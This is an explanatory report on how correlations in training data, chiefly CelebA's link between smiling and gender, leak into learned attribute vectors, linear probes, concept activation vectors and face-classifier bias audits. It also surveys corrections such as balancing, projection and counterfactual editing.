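# Dataset correlations that contaminate learned representations: from the CelebA smile vector to language-model probes

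## How a correlation in the data gets into a representation

When two properties often occur together in a machine-learning model's training examples, they can become mixed in what the model learns. The standard illustration comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which women smile more often than men. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) computed a direction for "smile" from these photographs. Using it to remove smiles from faces also made the faces more masculine.

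In this example, smiling is the target attribute, the property that someone wants a model or an analysis to capture. Gender is the confounding attribute, a property that co-occurs with the target in the data and gets into the representation along with it or in its place.

### Representations, directions and probes

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, and does its further computation on that vector, which is called the input's representation. A photograph's vector may have several hundred entries. A single entry need not have a plain meaning, but similar photographs tend to get similar vectors. A generative model also produces images from vectors, and the space of those vectors is called its latent space. If one part of the model encodes a portrait as a point in latent space, another part can decode that point, or one close by, into a picture.

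An attribute vector is a direction in latent space that should add or remove one attribute. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) gives the usual recipe for faces, which is to average the latent vectors of all images that have the attribute and subtract the average for all images that lack it. Adding the eyeglasses vector to a face's latent vector puts glasses on the face. But the subtraction keeps every average difference between the two groups of images, including differences in other attributes. The paper warned that the recipe would have problems with highly correlated attributes, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. In its edited faces, male features and mustaches appeared together.

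Directions can also be used to read properties from a representation. A linear probe is a linear classifier that an analyst fits on a model's representations to detect one property. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2015) introduced CelebA in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, where they fitted such classifiers on vectors from a face network and recognized smiling with 92% accuracy. Multiplying White's smile vector entry by entry with a face's vector and adding up the results also gave a smile score, which classified 87% of faces correctly. Researchers call a direction that represents a human concept inside a network a concept activation vector (CAV), and they often take it from the weights of a linear probe.

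Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose 95 of 100 cows in a training set stand on grass and nearly all the camels stand on sand. A classifier that relies on the ground gets most of the pictures right, and the five cows on sand hardly affect the average. Those five form a group, meaning the examples that share one combination of target and confounding attribute, and ERM doesn't count the examples in a small group more heavily than any others.

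### CelebA and its labels

MMLAB, a laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, made the *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* in 2015. Its official page lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people, all obtained from the Internet. Each image has 40 yes/no labels, some fairly concrete (eyeglasses, wearing a hat) and others matters of taste (attractive, big nose). Liu and colleagues say only that "a professional labeling company" supplied the labels. According to a footnote, professional photographers took the pictures, so CelebA is far from a random sample of human faces.

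Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) audited the labels in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. They first had two annotators independently relabel 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images. The annotators reached at least 95% agreement on only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about high cheekbones on 512 images, about as many as random guessing would produce. They disagreed about "male" on 23 images and "smiling" on 141, so people can label the confounding attribute in White's example (male) far more reliably than the target (smiling).

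Wu and colleagues then checked CelebA's own labels. Among 5,068 pairs of images that show the same picture of the same face, every attribute had some contradictory labels, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. For the 12 attributes on which people can agree, they also compared samples of the original labels with a new consensus and found that error rates differed between positive and negative labels. About 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong, against 0.4% of the "not bald" labels. For "mouth slightly open", about 21% of the "no" labels and under 2% of the "yes" labels were wrong. (The paper's abstract swaps these two rates, but its table and conclusion agree on this order.) Correcting this attribute across the whole dataset raised the share of images labeled "mouth slightly open" from 48% to 63%.

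These errors look systematic. The two rates together imply that roughly 12% of all "mouth slightly open" labels are wrong. If the mistakes were random, no model could match held-out labels much more than 88% of the time, but models trained on the original labels match them about 94% of the time. On the corrected labels, the same models scored only about 85%. The labelling company probably applied a stricter standard of "open" than Wu and colleagues did, and the models learned that standard. Systematic errors teach a model a different attribute, rather than mostly blurring what it learns as random errors do.

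### Where the contamination can sit

Contamination can be in the trained model, in the direction an analyst estimates from labelled examples, or in the dataset used to audit a model.

The cow classifier is contaminated because its output follows the ground, but its representation may still encode the target. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes classifiers trained on artificial images that pair a relevant feature with an irrelevant one. Even where accuracy on the worst group fell to 0%, a linear probe could still recover the relevant feature. This suggests that a contaminated model can be repaired by refitting only its last layer, the final weighted sum, on a small set in which all groups are equally large. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that after this repair, ordinarily trained networks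 did about as well as networks trained with a method designed to protect the worst group.

How well retraining the last layer works depends on which features the representation has kept. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training can harm the relevant feature when that feature is noisier than the irrelevant one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can improve results for the worst group, but the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

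An estimated direction can be contaminated even if nothing is wrong with the model. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed CAVs for the CelebA attributes and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The directions for smiling, high cheekbones and "mouth slightly open" were very similar, and those for mustache and makeup pointed in opposing directions, much as the labels co-occur or exclude each other. Without changing the network, they recomputed the directions with a penalty on every pair that is not at right angles, and the new directions separated faces with and without each attribute almost as well as before. They warn that too heavy a penalty yields perpendicular directions that no longer track any concept. A high cosine similarity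 can arise from the analyst's examples or from a network that really does encode two attributes together. Recomputing the direction on examples in which the two attributes are uncorrelated would help to tell these apart.

An auditor who wants to find out whether a model treats men and women differently typically runs it on photographs of both and compares the answers. If the men in the photographs are outdoors more often, part of the gap may be the model's response to the outdoors. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four photograph collections widely used for such audits. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in each picture guessed the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers then altered the pictures without changing the person's apparent gender and measured bias again. For models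 that answer questions about images, their bias score is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between photographs of men and photographs of women, on questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" Weakly blurring the background changed this score by 166% for one model on one collection.

That percentage is relative to the original score, so it can be huge when that score is small. The comparison with lighting is better evidence. Lighting was only weakly related to gender in most of the collections, and altering it mostly changed the scores by less than 10%, calculated the same way.

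A remedy does little if it is applied in the wrong place. Recomputing a smile vector doesn't change a smile classifier's decisions. Retraining the classifier doesn't remove a correlation between gender and background in the test photographs, and that correlation can make a fair model fail an audit or an unfair one pass. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a dataset free of these correlations, and they recommend that auditors publish, with each bias score, how much it changes when the background or the objects change.

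### Where the correlation comes from

The correlation itself can come from the way people collected the examples, from the way they labelled them, or from the world.

White attributed the link between gender and smiling in CelebA to sampling bias in how the images were collected. That is plausible for a set of professional celebrity photographs, but women also smile more than men in very different material. *A Century of Portraits* (Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues, 2015) measured lip curvature in 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. Smiles grew broader over the century, and women smiled more than men throughout. *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions* (McDuff, Kodra and colleagues, 2017) used webcam recordings of 1,862 people watching advertisements at home. Women smiled in 26.0% of the recordings and men in 19.7%, a gap of 6.3 percentage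 points, compared with about 13 in CelebA. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because the people watching advertisements were not posing for a photographer. Still, a real difference in behaviour probably accounts for some of CelebA's correlation, and the choice of pictures may have strengthened it.

Labelling may also have added to the correlation. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested whether annotators label a woman's face "happy" more readily than a man's when both show the same expression. To control for expression, they used software that detects the movement of particular facial muscles, after checking that it was equally accurate for men and women. In AffectNet, a large set of web photographs, annotators labelled 86% of women's faces with both raised cheeks and raised lip corners "happy", compared with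 78% of men's. The other web collections showed similar differences. Two laboratory collections did not, but they may have been too small for the test to detect a modest difference. Chen and Joo did not test CelebA, and "smiling" requires less interpretation than "happy", but it still requires some, as the 141 disagreements in the audit by Wu and colleagues show.

The bias carried over into models. Chen and Joo trained a classifier on one of the web collections and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36% of men and 36% of women were happy. It classified 39% of the women and 33% of the men as happy. After they evened out the labels, the two figures were nearly equal, but they had also balanced the training images, so the new labels may not account for all of the improvement. Methods designed for skewed collections helped less. The best removed about half of the gap, and one widened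 it.

White found a labelling effect in CelebA. Subtracting the vector for "blurry" made pictures sharper but also brighter, and he concluded that the labellers had tended to call dark pictures blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he could not balance the examples by brightness. Instead, he blurred a large set of photographs by computer and used the difference between the blurred and original versions as his new vector. Subtracting it sharpened the pictures without brightening them.

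Some correlations would remain however carefully the data were collected and labelled. Most people who smile for a photograph also open their mouths, and people who wear heavy makeup usually wear lipstick. An analyst can still separate such a pair by balancing the data, which means repeating, dropping or reweighting examples until the confounding attribute is equally common with and without the target. White did this for smiling and open mouths and got two vectors that he could apply independently. However, balancing relies on the labels, and one in five of the "no" labels for open mouths is wrong by Wu and colleagues' standard, so open mouths may still be more common in one group even when the labels are balanced.

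### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link is due to chance or to a third variable. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on causality. The most common objection, raised in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to generalize to new data. Other papers objected that it is irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it does harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers raised more than one objection.

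Bell and Wang's example shows how much these meanings differ. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet someone could predict the tides reasonably well from moonlight.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class label. But models learn the attribute because it does predict the label in the training data, so "non-predictive" has to refer to what the label ought to mean, which a person decides. For the cases in this report, a workable definition of a spurious correlation is an association in the training data that does not define the target and may fail to hold elsewhere.

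Whether a model can safely rely on open mouths to detect smiles depends on its use. A camera that takes the picture when everyone smiles works almost as well if it relies on them, but an editing tool that does so cannot produce a closed-mouth smile. Gender is also correlated with smiling in CelebA, and a classifier that uses it may score slightly higher on CelebA's test images while missing more of the men who smile.

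## The smile vector that also changed gender

In 2016 Tom White, a design lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, ran a Twitter bot called Smilevector that altered people's expressions in photographs. According to the university's *Turning that frown upside down with creative coding*, the bot checked whether the person was smiling, added or removed a smile accordingly, and showed the change as an animation. Engadget's *Twitter-bot plasters creepy smiles on celebrities' faces* (2016) reported that it worked on pictures it found online and pictures people submitted.

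For the smile experiments in his paper, White used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model with an encoder and a decoder. The VAE learned from CelebA's photographs alone, and White used the labels only afterwards, to compute the smile vector by the usual difference of averages. He noticed in the bot's pictures that subtracting the vector also added male features. Adding it does the reverse. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay about tools built on generative models, describes White's finding as faces looking more feminine when they gain a smile.

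White traced the fault to the labels. His table gives the share of CelebA images in each group ("women" here means faces without the label "male"):

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |
| All | 42% | 58% | 100% |

White's text mistakenly gives the dataset's shares of men and women, 42% and 58%, as the proportions of each who smile. The table implies that about 40% of the men (17/42) and about 53% of the women (31/58) smile.

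### How gender gets into the average

A simple model of the latent space predicts how much gender the smile vector should contain. Suppose that the latent vector z of a face is a sum:

z = b + S·s + M·m + noise

Here b is a baseline face, s is the change a smile makes, and m is the change from a woman's face to a man's. S is 1 if the person smiles and 0 if not, and M is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The noise is everything else in the picture, and is assumed to average zero among both smiling and unsmiling faces.

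Every smiling face contributes s to the average of the smiling faces, but only the men contribute m. That average is therefore b + s + P(male given smile)·m. The average of the unsmiling faces is b + P(male given no smile)·m. Subtracting the second from the first gives

s + [P(male given smile) − P(male given no smile)]·m

In White's table, men make up 35.4% of the smiling faces (17/48) and 48.1% of the unsmiling ones (25/52). His first smile vector was therefore about s − 0.127m, where s is the change from adding a smile alone and m is the change from a woman's face to a man's. Subtracting this vector from a smiling woman's face removes the smile but also moves her about an eighth of the way toward a man's face.

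Multiplying the smile vector to get a stronger change of expression also multiplies its gender part, so even an eighth may become noticeable. Other differences between smiling and unsmiling faces may not average out either. If smiling women in CelebA wear more makeup than unsmiling women, the vector also includes makeup, and removing a smile removes some of it. White showed the gender change in example pictures but did not measure it over many faces, so there is no observed figure to compare with the predicted eighth.

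### Balancing by repetition

White fixed this by repeating images to balance the data before he computed the averages. This works because the formula's term in m vanishes when men make up the same share of the smiling and the unsmiling faces.

One way to do this is to weight the faces so that men make up half of each set. Among the smiling faces, each man gets 31/17, or 1.82, times the weight of each woman. Among the unsmiling faces, the factor is 27/25, or 1.08. The two averages become b + s + 0.5m and b + 0.5m, so their difference is s. Computing one smile vector from the men and another from the women, then averaging the two, gives exactly the same result.

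In White's example, the male features disappeared, though this evidence is again visual. The correction takes little work because it changes only the averages and leaves the encoder and decoder as they are.

The model also assumes that men and women share the same smile vector s. But a smile may change a bearded face differently from a clean-shaven one, and then the balanced vector, which is the mean of two smile vectors, would fit neither group exactly. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* raises the same doubt about typefaces. Type designers use different rules to make serif and sans-serif typefaces bold, so there is no obvious reason why one constant vector should work for both.

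Balancing also corrects only for attributes that the analyst thinks of and has labels for. Smiling and gender make four groups, and each further yes/no attribute doubles the number. Ten attributes make 1,024 groups, many of them probably tiny or empty. All 40 of CelebA's attributes would make more than a trillion groups, while the dataset has about 200,000 images.

### Sampling bias or a real difference

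White attributed the link between gender and smiling to sampling bias, but given the yearbook portraits and webcam recordings in the previous section, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the webcam study, McDuff and colleagues also compared five countries. The share of recordings with a smile was higher for women than for men by 5.7 percentage points in the UK, 6.1 in Germany and 8.8 in the United States. The difference was not statistically significant in the other two countries.

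Photographs that people choose for themselves can show a much wider gap. Kiva is a non-profit website where members of the public lend small sums to borrowers, who post a profile picture. Athey, Karlan and colleagues (2026) report in *Smiles in Profiles* that 77% of female borrowers smile in their pictures, compared with 33% of male borrowers. An image-recognition network labelled both smiles and gender. If it detects smiles more readily on women's faces, as Chen and Joo's classifier did, the true gap is smaller, but that error is unlikely to explain the whole 44-point gap.

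Two studies suggest that women smile more intensely than men. *Association of intensity and dominance of CEOs’ smiles with corporate performance* finds that female company leaders smile much more strongly than male ones, by about one standard deviation, though it compares only 13 women with 396 men. *Demographic effects on facial emotion expression* finds that women expressing happiness raise the corners of their lips slightly more than men do, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but finds no significant difference in how much they raise their cheeks.

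A representative collection of photographs would therefore probably still show women smiling more than men, and a smile vector computed from it would contain some gender. The choice of photographs mainly affects how much gender the vector contains. With Kiva's rates and equal numbers of men and women, men would make up 30% of the smiling faces and 74% of the unsmiling ones. The smile vector would be s − 0.44m, which has more than three times as much gender in it as CelebA's.

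White balanced smiles and open mouths in the same way, although they are correlated in the real world too. In CelebA, 36% of the images show a smile with an open mouth, 12% a smile with a closed mouth, 12% an open mouth without a smile, and 40% neither, so mouths are open in 75% of the smiling faces and 23% of the unsmiling ones. If s is the change that smiling alone makes and o is the change that opening the mouth makes, the unbalanced smile vector is s + 0.52o, and adding it opens a closed mouth about halfway. Balancing the data requires counting each smiling face with a closed mouth three times and each unsmiling face with an open mouth about 3.3 times.

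### Synthetic vectors for attributes without labels

White wanted a blur vector to subtract because VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures. The model also explains why subtracting his first one unintentionally brightened the pictures. That vector contained "dark" with a coefficient equal to the share of dark pictures among the blurry images minus their share among the sharp ones. White had no labels to compute either share.

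He replaced it with what he called a synthetic attribute vector, the difference between photographs he had put through a blur filter and their originals. Each photograph appears once in both sets, so both contain the same share of dark pictures, men and people in hats. These attributes cancel out, as do any that nobody has thought of. Balancing cannot achieve this because it handles one named attribute at a time. The remaining difference is the effect of the filter, which may differ from the blur of a moving camera.

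The method needs a procedure that adds only the target attribute. White had no such procedure for smiles, which was why he computed a smile vector. His demonstration *Neural Puppet* (2016), shown at a machine-learning conference, came close. Visitors could have two photographs of themselves taken, for example with and without a smile, and use the difference between the two as an attribute vector for other faces. Gender and age cancel because both photographs show the same person, but a vector from a single pair also keeps any accidental change between the shots, such as a tilt of the head.

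### Projection

Balancing requires labelled images and an encoder. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction that works on the directions alone. Their method, InterFaceGAN, is for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. A standard GAN has no encoder, so Shen and colleagues could not average the latent vectors of real photographs. Instead, they fed random latent vectors to a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 higher-quality CelebA images, and scored the resulting faces for smile, gender, age, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute, they then fitted a linear classifier on the latent vectors and used its weights as the direction.

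Let n₁ be the direction for eyeglasses and n₂ the direction for gender, both of length 1. The product n₁·n₂ is then the cosine of the angle between them. Projection replaces n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂

The new direction is perpendicular to n₂, so moving along it doesn't change the gender classifier's score. In Shen and colleagues' examples, making a face older also made it more male until they projected out gender. Adding eyeglasses changed both age and gender until they projected out both.

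Projection weakens the intended effect. If the cosine between the two original directions is c, a step along the projected direction raises the target's score by 1 − c² times as much as a step along the original. The cosine between gender and eyeglasses was 0.52, so the eyeglasses score rises by 73% of the original amount. The cosine between smile and gender was only −0.10, so projection reduces the effect on the smile score by 1%.

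That small negative cosine is close to the correlation of −0.13 calculated from White's table. The two are comparable because the GAN's latent vectors come from a standard normal distribution, for which the correlation between two linear scores equals the cosine between their directions. Shen and colleagues checked this on 500,000 generated faces and found correlations of −0.08 between smile and gender and 0.47 between gender and eyeglasses, both near the cosines. So the GAN, which never received a label, appears to have learned the link between gender and smiling from the pictures.

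The two figures are not quite on the same scale, though, because a correlation looks weaker between yes/no labels than between graded scores. If each label comes from splitting a normally distributed score near its middle, White's −0.13 corresponds to about −0.20 between the scores. Either this GAN reproduced only part of the correlation, or the correlation is weaker in CelebA-HQ.

Projection also depends on having a clean direction to remove. If an analyst computes both vectors by White's first recipe, the gender vector is contaminated too, and comes out as m − 0.13s because men smile less often than women by 13 percentage points. If s and m have the same length and are at right angles, projecting this gender vector out of the smile vector leaves about 0.97s + 0.13m. The gender part is as large as before but has the opposite sign, so removing a smile would now make a face more feminine.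 Balancing the data before computing the gender vector avoids this.

A second difficulty arose with StyleGAN, a later type of GAN that first converts each random vector into another vector and then produces the image from that. In the space of these second vectors, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that added eyeglasses even though it was almost at right angles to the eyeglasses direction. There was almost nothing to subtract, so projection hardly changed the result. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't prove that an edit changes only the intended attribute, and someone still has to inspect or measure the edited faces.

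### Correcting all the attributes at once

Prabhu, Yap and colleagues (2019) wanted to correct for all 40 CelebA attributes together in *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets*. They worked mainly with Glow, a generative model that can convert any image into a latent vector and back without loss. In their main example, they added increasing amounts of the vector for the label "attractive" to photographs of Barack Obama and Leonardo DiCaprio, and both men came to look almost like white women with blond hair.

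Their method begins with the labels alone. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and which here describes how yes/no attributes depend on one another. It treats the log-odds of each attribute as a constant plus a weight for every other attribute that is present. A weight therefore measures the link between two attributes when the remaining 38 stay fixed, and the fitting procedure sets most of the weak ones to zero. The attributes that keep a nonzero weight are the neighbours of the target. Prabhu and colleagues then corrected each attribute vector vᵢ by subtracting its neighbours' vectors in proportion to their weights wᵢₖ:

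vᵢ − μ·Σ wᵢₖvₖ

The number μ sets the strength of the correction. They chose values between 0.1 and 0.2 because these gave the most pleasing pictures. In their examples, the corrected lipstick vector puts lipstick on men and on dark-skinned faces without making them blond or female.

This does not necessarily subtract the right amount, because the contamination in a difference of averages depends on differences between percentages, while an Ising weight is a change in log-odds. White's tables allow a rough check. With only smiling and gender in the model, the weight is the logarithm of (17 × 27)/(25 × 31), or −0.52. The correction then adds between 0.05 and 0.10 of the male vector, but about 0.13 is needed to cancel the contamination. For smiles and open mouths, the weight is 2.3, so the correction removes between 0.23 and 0.46 of the open-mouth vector, but 0.52 is needed. The weights in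 the full model will differ, but in both of these cases the correction is in the right direction and too small. Prabhu and colleagues present the method as work in progress and judge it by example pictures.

Prabhu and colleagues also compared the Ising weights with the angles between the uncorrected attribute vectors and found a strong relationship (r = −0.74 between weight and cosine distance). Attributes that occur together in the labels have vectors that point in similar directions. They conclude that co-occurrence has shaped Glow's latent space, but averaging would produce some of this relationship in any latent space. Suppose a model represents smiles and open mouths as two vectors, s and o, of equal length and at right angles. White's method gives s + 0.52o for smiles and o + 0.52s for open mouths, and the cosine between these is 0.82.

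By the same reasoning, the vectors for "smiling" and "male" should have a cosine of about −0.25, which makes an earlier result puzzling. In *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2016) trained a VAE on CelebA and computed vectors for 13 attributes, including "male", each from 1,000 images with the attribute and 1,000 without. They describe the smiling vector as uncorrelated with most of the others, apart from a weak negative correlation with pale skin, and they saw no other change in the faces when they added smiles.

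Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with samples of 1,000 the difference in the share of men should rarely be more than four or five percentage points away from 12.7. Hou and colleagues show the correlations as coloured circles without numbers, so a faint circle for "male" may have been hard to notice beside the much stronger ones. Their network's encodings of smiles and male features may also have overlapped slightly, offsetting the effect. Smiling women did form their own cluster in their map of 1,600 encoded faces.

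### Later editing methods

It matters most that a smile edit leaves gender unchanged when researchers use the edited faces as evidence. To test whether a smile by itself attracts lenders, Athey and colleagues used GANs to make versions of a borrower's picture that differed in one feature, then asked participants to choose between pairs of profiles. A smile clearly raised the chance of being chosen, but participants also chose male profiles about 32% less often than otherwise identical female ones. If the smile edit had also made faces slightly more feminine, part of the apparent effect of smiling would have been a preference for women. Athey and colleagues say their edit left gender unchanged.

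Attribute vectors have outlasted the models White made them for, although *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* predicted in 2017 that they were unlikely to last. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and researchers steer these along linear directions too. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) computes directions for smiles, glasses and age from positive and negative examples. Some of these directions also changed gender or age, and the paper adds a step for separating pairs of directions.

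The problem is more severe for hair colour. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, note that 97% of the blond faces in their data are female, so a direction for "blond" can also encode gender. They learn a separate direction for each attribute and add the ones they want, so a "male" direction can offset the female part of "blond". When they asked for blond men, 68.4% of the generated faces matched, compared with 46.7% for an earlier method. For men with other hair colours, the figure was 98.4%. Classifiers judged the matches, and they may also be less accurate on blond men.

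Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, use a method closer to White's balancing. They edit single facial movements that people seldom make in isolation, such as raising the inner part of the eyebrows. To find the direction for one movement, they fit a linear model that predicts it from the latent vector and the labels for other movements. Those labels account for what the movements share, so the weights on the latent vector describe the target movement. If the effects add up, this has the same effect as balancing without dividing the data into thousands of groups.

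Kirchner and colleagues leave out labels such as "surprised", which result from the facial movements, because including a shared result can create a correlation between causes that were unrelated. Their main dataset does not label eyeglasses, beards, gender or age, so they learn directions for these from CelebA. They decide by trial which directions to project out, since projection can weaken the edit where two attributes really overlap.

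The average absolute correlation between movements was 0.16 in the real images and 0.09 in the edited and synthetic ones. The second figure is hard to interpret because each generated face has exactly one of twelve movements switched on, which alone produces a correlation of −0.09 between every pair. Perfect edits would give an average of 0.09, but edits with some leakage might give about the same, because leakage tends to push the correlations upward from −0.09 and could leave their average size almost unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues' other test provides stronger evidence. Detectors that they trained with the generated faces became more accurate and were less likely to confuse movements that often occur together.

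*DoubleGen* (2025) corrects the whole generator. It trains diffusion models to produce faces as they would look if everyone smiled, and uses CelebA's other 39 attributes to account for who smiles in the actual data. No photographs of such a population exist. The test images come from ordinary CelebA, where about half the people smile, so scoring how closely the generated faces resemble them is only an indirect check.

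*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) builds a test in which the correlation between gender and hair color is known exactly. It draws 20,000 CelebA faces so that men make up 60% of the brown-haired people and 10% of the blond ones. Only 600 of the faces are blond men. Simple balancing would have to count each of them nine times as much as a blond woman, so any peculiarities in those 600 pictures would strongly affect the result.

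*Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) computes directions from a diffusion model's weights rather than from example images, on the grounds that directions found by sampling images depend on the sample. This rules out contamination from the analyst's examples, but a correlation that the model learned from its training images can still appear in the directions. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adjusts internal features of a diffusion model, and in its examples, changing gender leaves expressions and eyeglasses unchanged.

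A correct direction is of little use if the generator tends not to produce the combination of attributes. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), an edit toward "male" keeps the length of a woman's hair but removes her makeup, in line with the correlations in CelebA. When the paper tries to add beards to women, a simpler method adds facial hair that looks artificial. The paper's own method avoids combinations that are rare in CelebA, and it returns the woman's face almost unchanged, without a beard.

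## Auditing face classifiers when the audit inherits the correlation

A classifier trained on CelebA can learn the link between gender and smiling just as a generative model can. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained an ordinary image classifier to recognize smiles in CelebA photographs and counted its mistakes separately for different groups of faces. In this excerpt from their results, "women" again means faces without the label "male":

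| Group | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces missed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Men | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Heavy makeup | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| No heavy makeup | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Goatee | 10.5% | 13.0% |

Overall accuracy hardly shows these differences, at 90.0% for women and 88.4% for men. Together, the error rates and accuracies imply that 56% of the women are smiling and the classifier labels 61% as smiling. For men, the figures are 40% and 43%. The classifier therefore overcounts smiles in both groups and widens the gap between women and men from about 16 to 18 percentage points.

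A classifier that treats a feminine face as evidence of a smile would make errors like these. Women also tend to smile more intensely than men, which may make their smiles easier to detect but would not explain the false alarms. Women in CelebA also differ from men in makeup, hair and much else, so the table cannot show which feature causes the errors.

### Changing one feature at a time

To find out, Denton and colleagues used counterfactuals, copies of a face in which one feature changes and the rest stays the same. Real photographs rarely come in such pairs, so they generated the faces with a GAN. Their test has four steps:

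1. They trained the GAN's generator, G, on CelebA. It turns a latent vector z of 128 random numbers into a picture of a face, G(z).
2. They trained an encoder to do the reverse, by giving it generated faces and having it predict the latent vectors behind them. With the encoder, they could also find latent vectors for real photographs.
3. For each attribute, they encoded 800 labelled photographs with it and 800 without it, and fitted a linear classifier to 80% of these vectors. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1, is the attribute vector d.
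4. They generated one face from z and another from z + d, and ran the smile classifier f on both. The average difference in its score, over many random z, is the sensitivity:

S = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))]

They also counted how often the classifier's answer changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and the reverse.

This test only works if d contains no smile, because the classifier's output should change when a smile appears. The error rates imply that about 62% of the faces with heavy makeup smile, compared with 42% of the others, so a makeup vector fitted to a random sample might add part of a smile. Denton and colleagues therefore balanced smiling in the examples for each attribute, as White had balanced gender. They also balanced gender to separate the many attributes correlated with it.

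Denton and colleagues chose not to compute a vector for "male" itself. CelebA's label treats gender as binary and visible, and the photographs show only a narrow range of gender expression. Moving faces along such a vector would change several stereotyped features at once, and they recommend editing only observable features, such as a beard. Their test therefore doesn't measure the effect of gender as a whole.

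The classifier's answers depended on features that should not matter. On some faces, they changed when the edit altered apparent age, blond hair, makeup or beard stubble, even though the mouth looked nearly the same. The score rose or fell roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and the effect was largest for faces the classifier had scored as ambiguous. To check that the classifier's answers on generated faces were stable, the researchers generated new faces from points between the latent vectors of pairs of faces it had classified as smiling. The classifier labeled 98% of the new faces as smiling too.

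### What the edits changed besides their target

The makeup vector often changed the style or color of the hair as well, and sometimes changed its length or added or removed a beard. If the smile score changes after such an edit, the cause may be the makeup, the hair or the beard. Balancing smiling and gender did not remove CelebA's other correlations from the examples or from the generator.

Some side effects are legitimate. Denton and colleagues consider it appropriate, for example, that the vector for "young" also changes hair color and baldness. An auditor testing how a classifier treats older people should let the hair turn gray, but an auditor testing how it treats wrinkles should keep the hair color fixed.

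Denton and colleagues judged the edited faces by eye and proposed having more people rate which attributes seem to change in each edit. Later audits collected such ratings. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) generates grids of faces that vary in several attributes at once, such as hair length and skin tone. People then describe each face, and the audit compares a classifier's answers with their descriptions. This experimental method changed the conclusions about bias in two gender classifiers. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applies a similar method to software that decides whether two pictures show the same person, using 10,200 synthetic faces and 555,000 human annotations. An edit can still change the wrong attribute, but the annotations record the change so that the analyst can account for it.

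### The same fault in concept activation vectors

An auditor can also change the network's representation of an image instead of the image itself. A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction that stands for a concept inside the network. For each image of a class, the auditor calculates whether moving the representation slightly along the CAV would raise the network's score for that class. The TCAV ("testing with CAVs") score is the share of images for which it would.

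The method needs no generator, but it still computes the CAV from examples with and without the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong, using artificial images of colored, textured shapes that included the class "striped triangles". When every combination of color, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for that class across several layers. In a second dataset, where triangles were the only red shapes, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were more similar, and "red" also had a high TCAV score for striped triangles.

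Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the second network used color, because it recognized all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. This shows that the network didn't need red, but it may still have given red a little weight, since red indicates a triangle in this dataset. The TCAV score can't show whether it did. The score measures how often a step along the CAV raises the class score, not by how much, so a high score could come from slight reliance on red or from a "red" vector that partly encodes "triangle".

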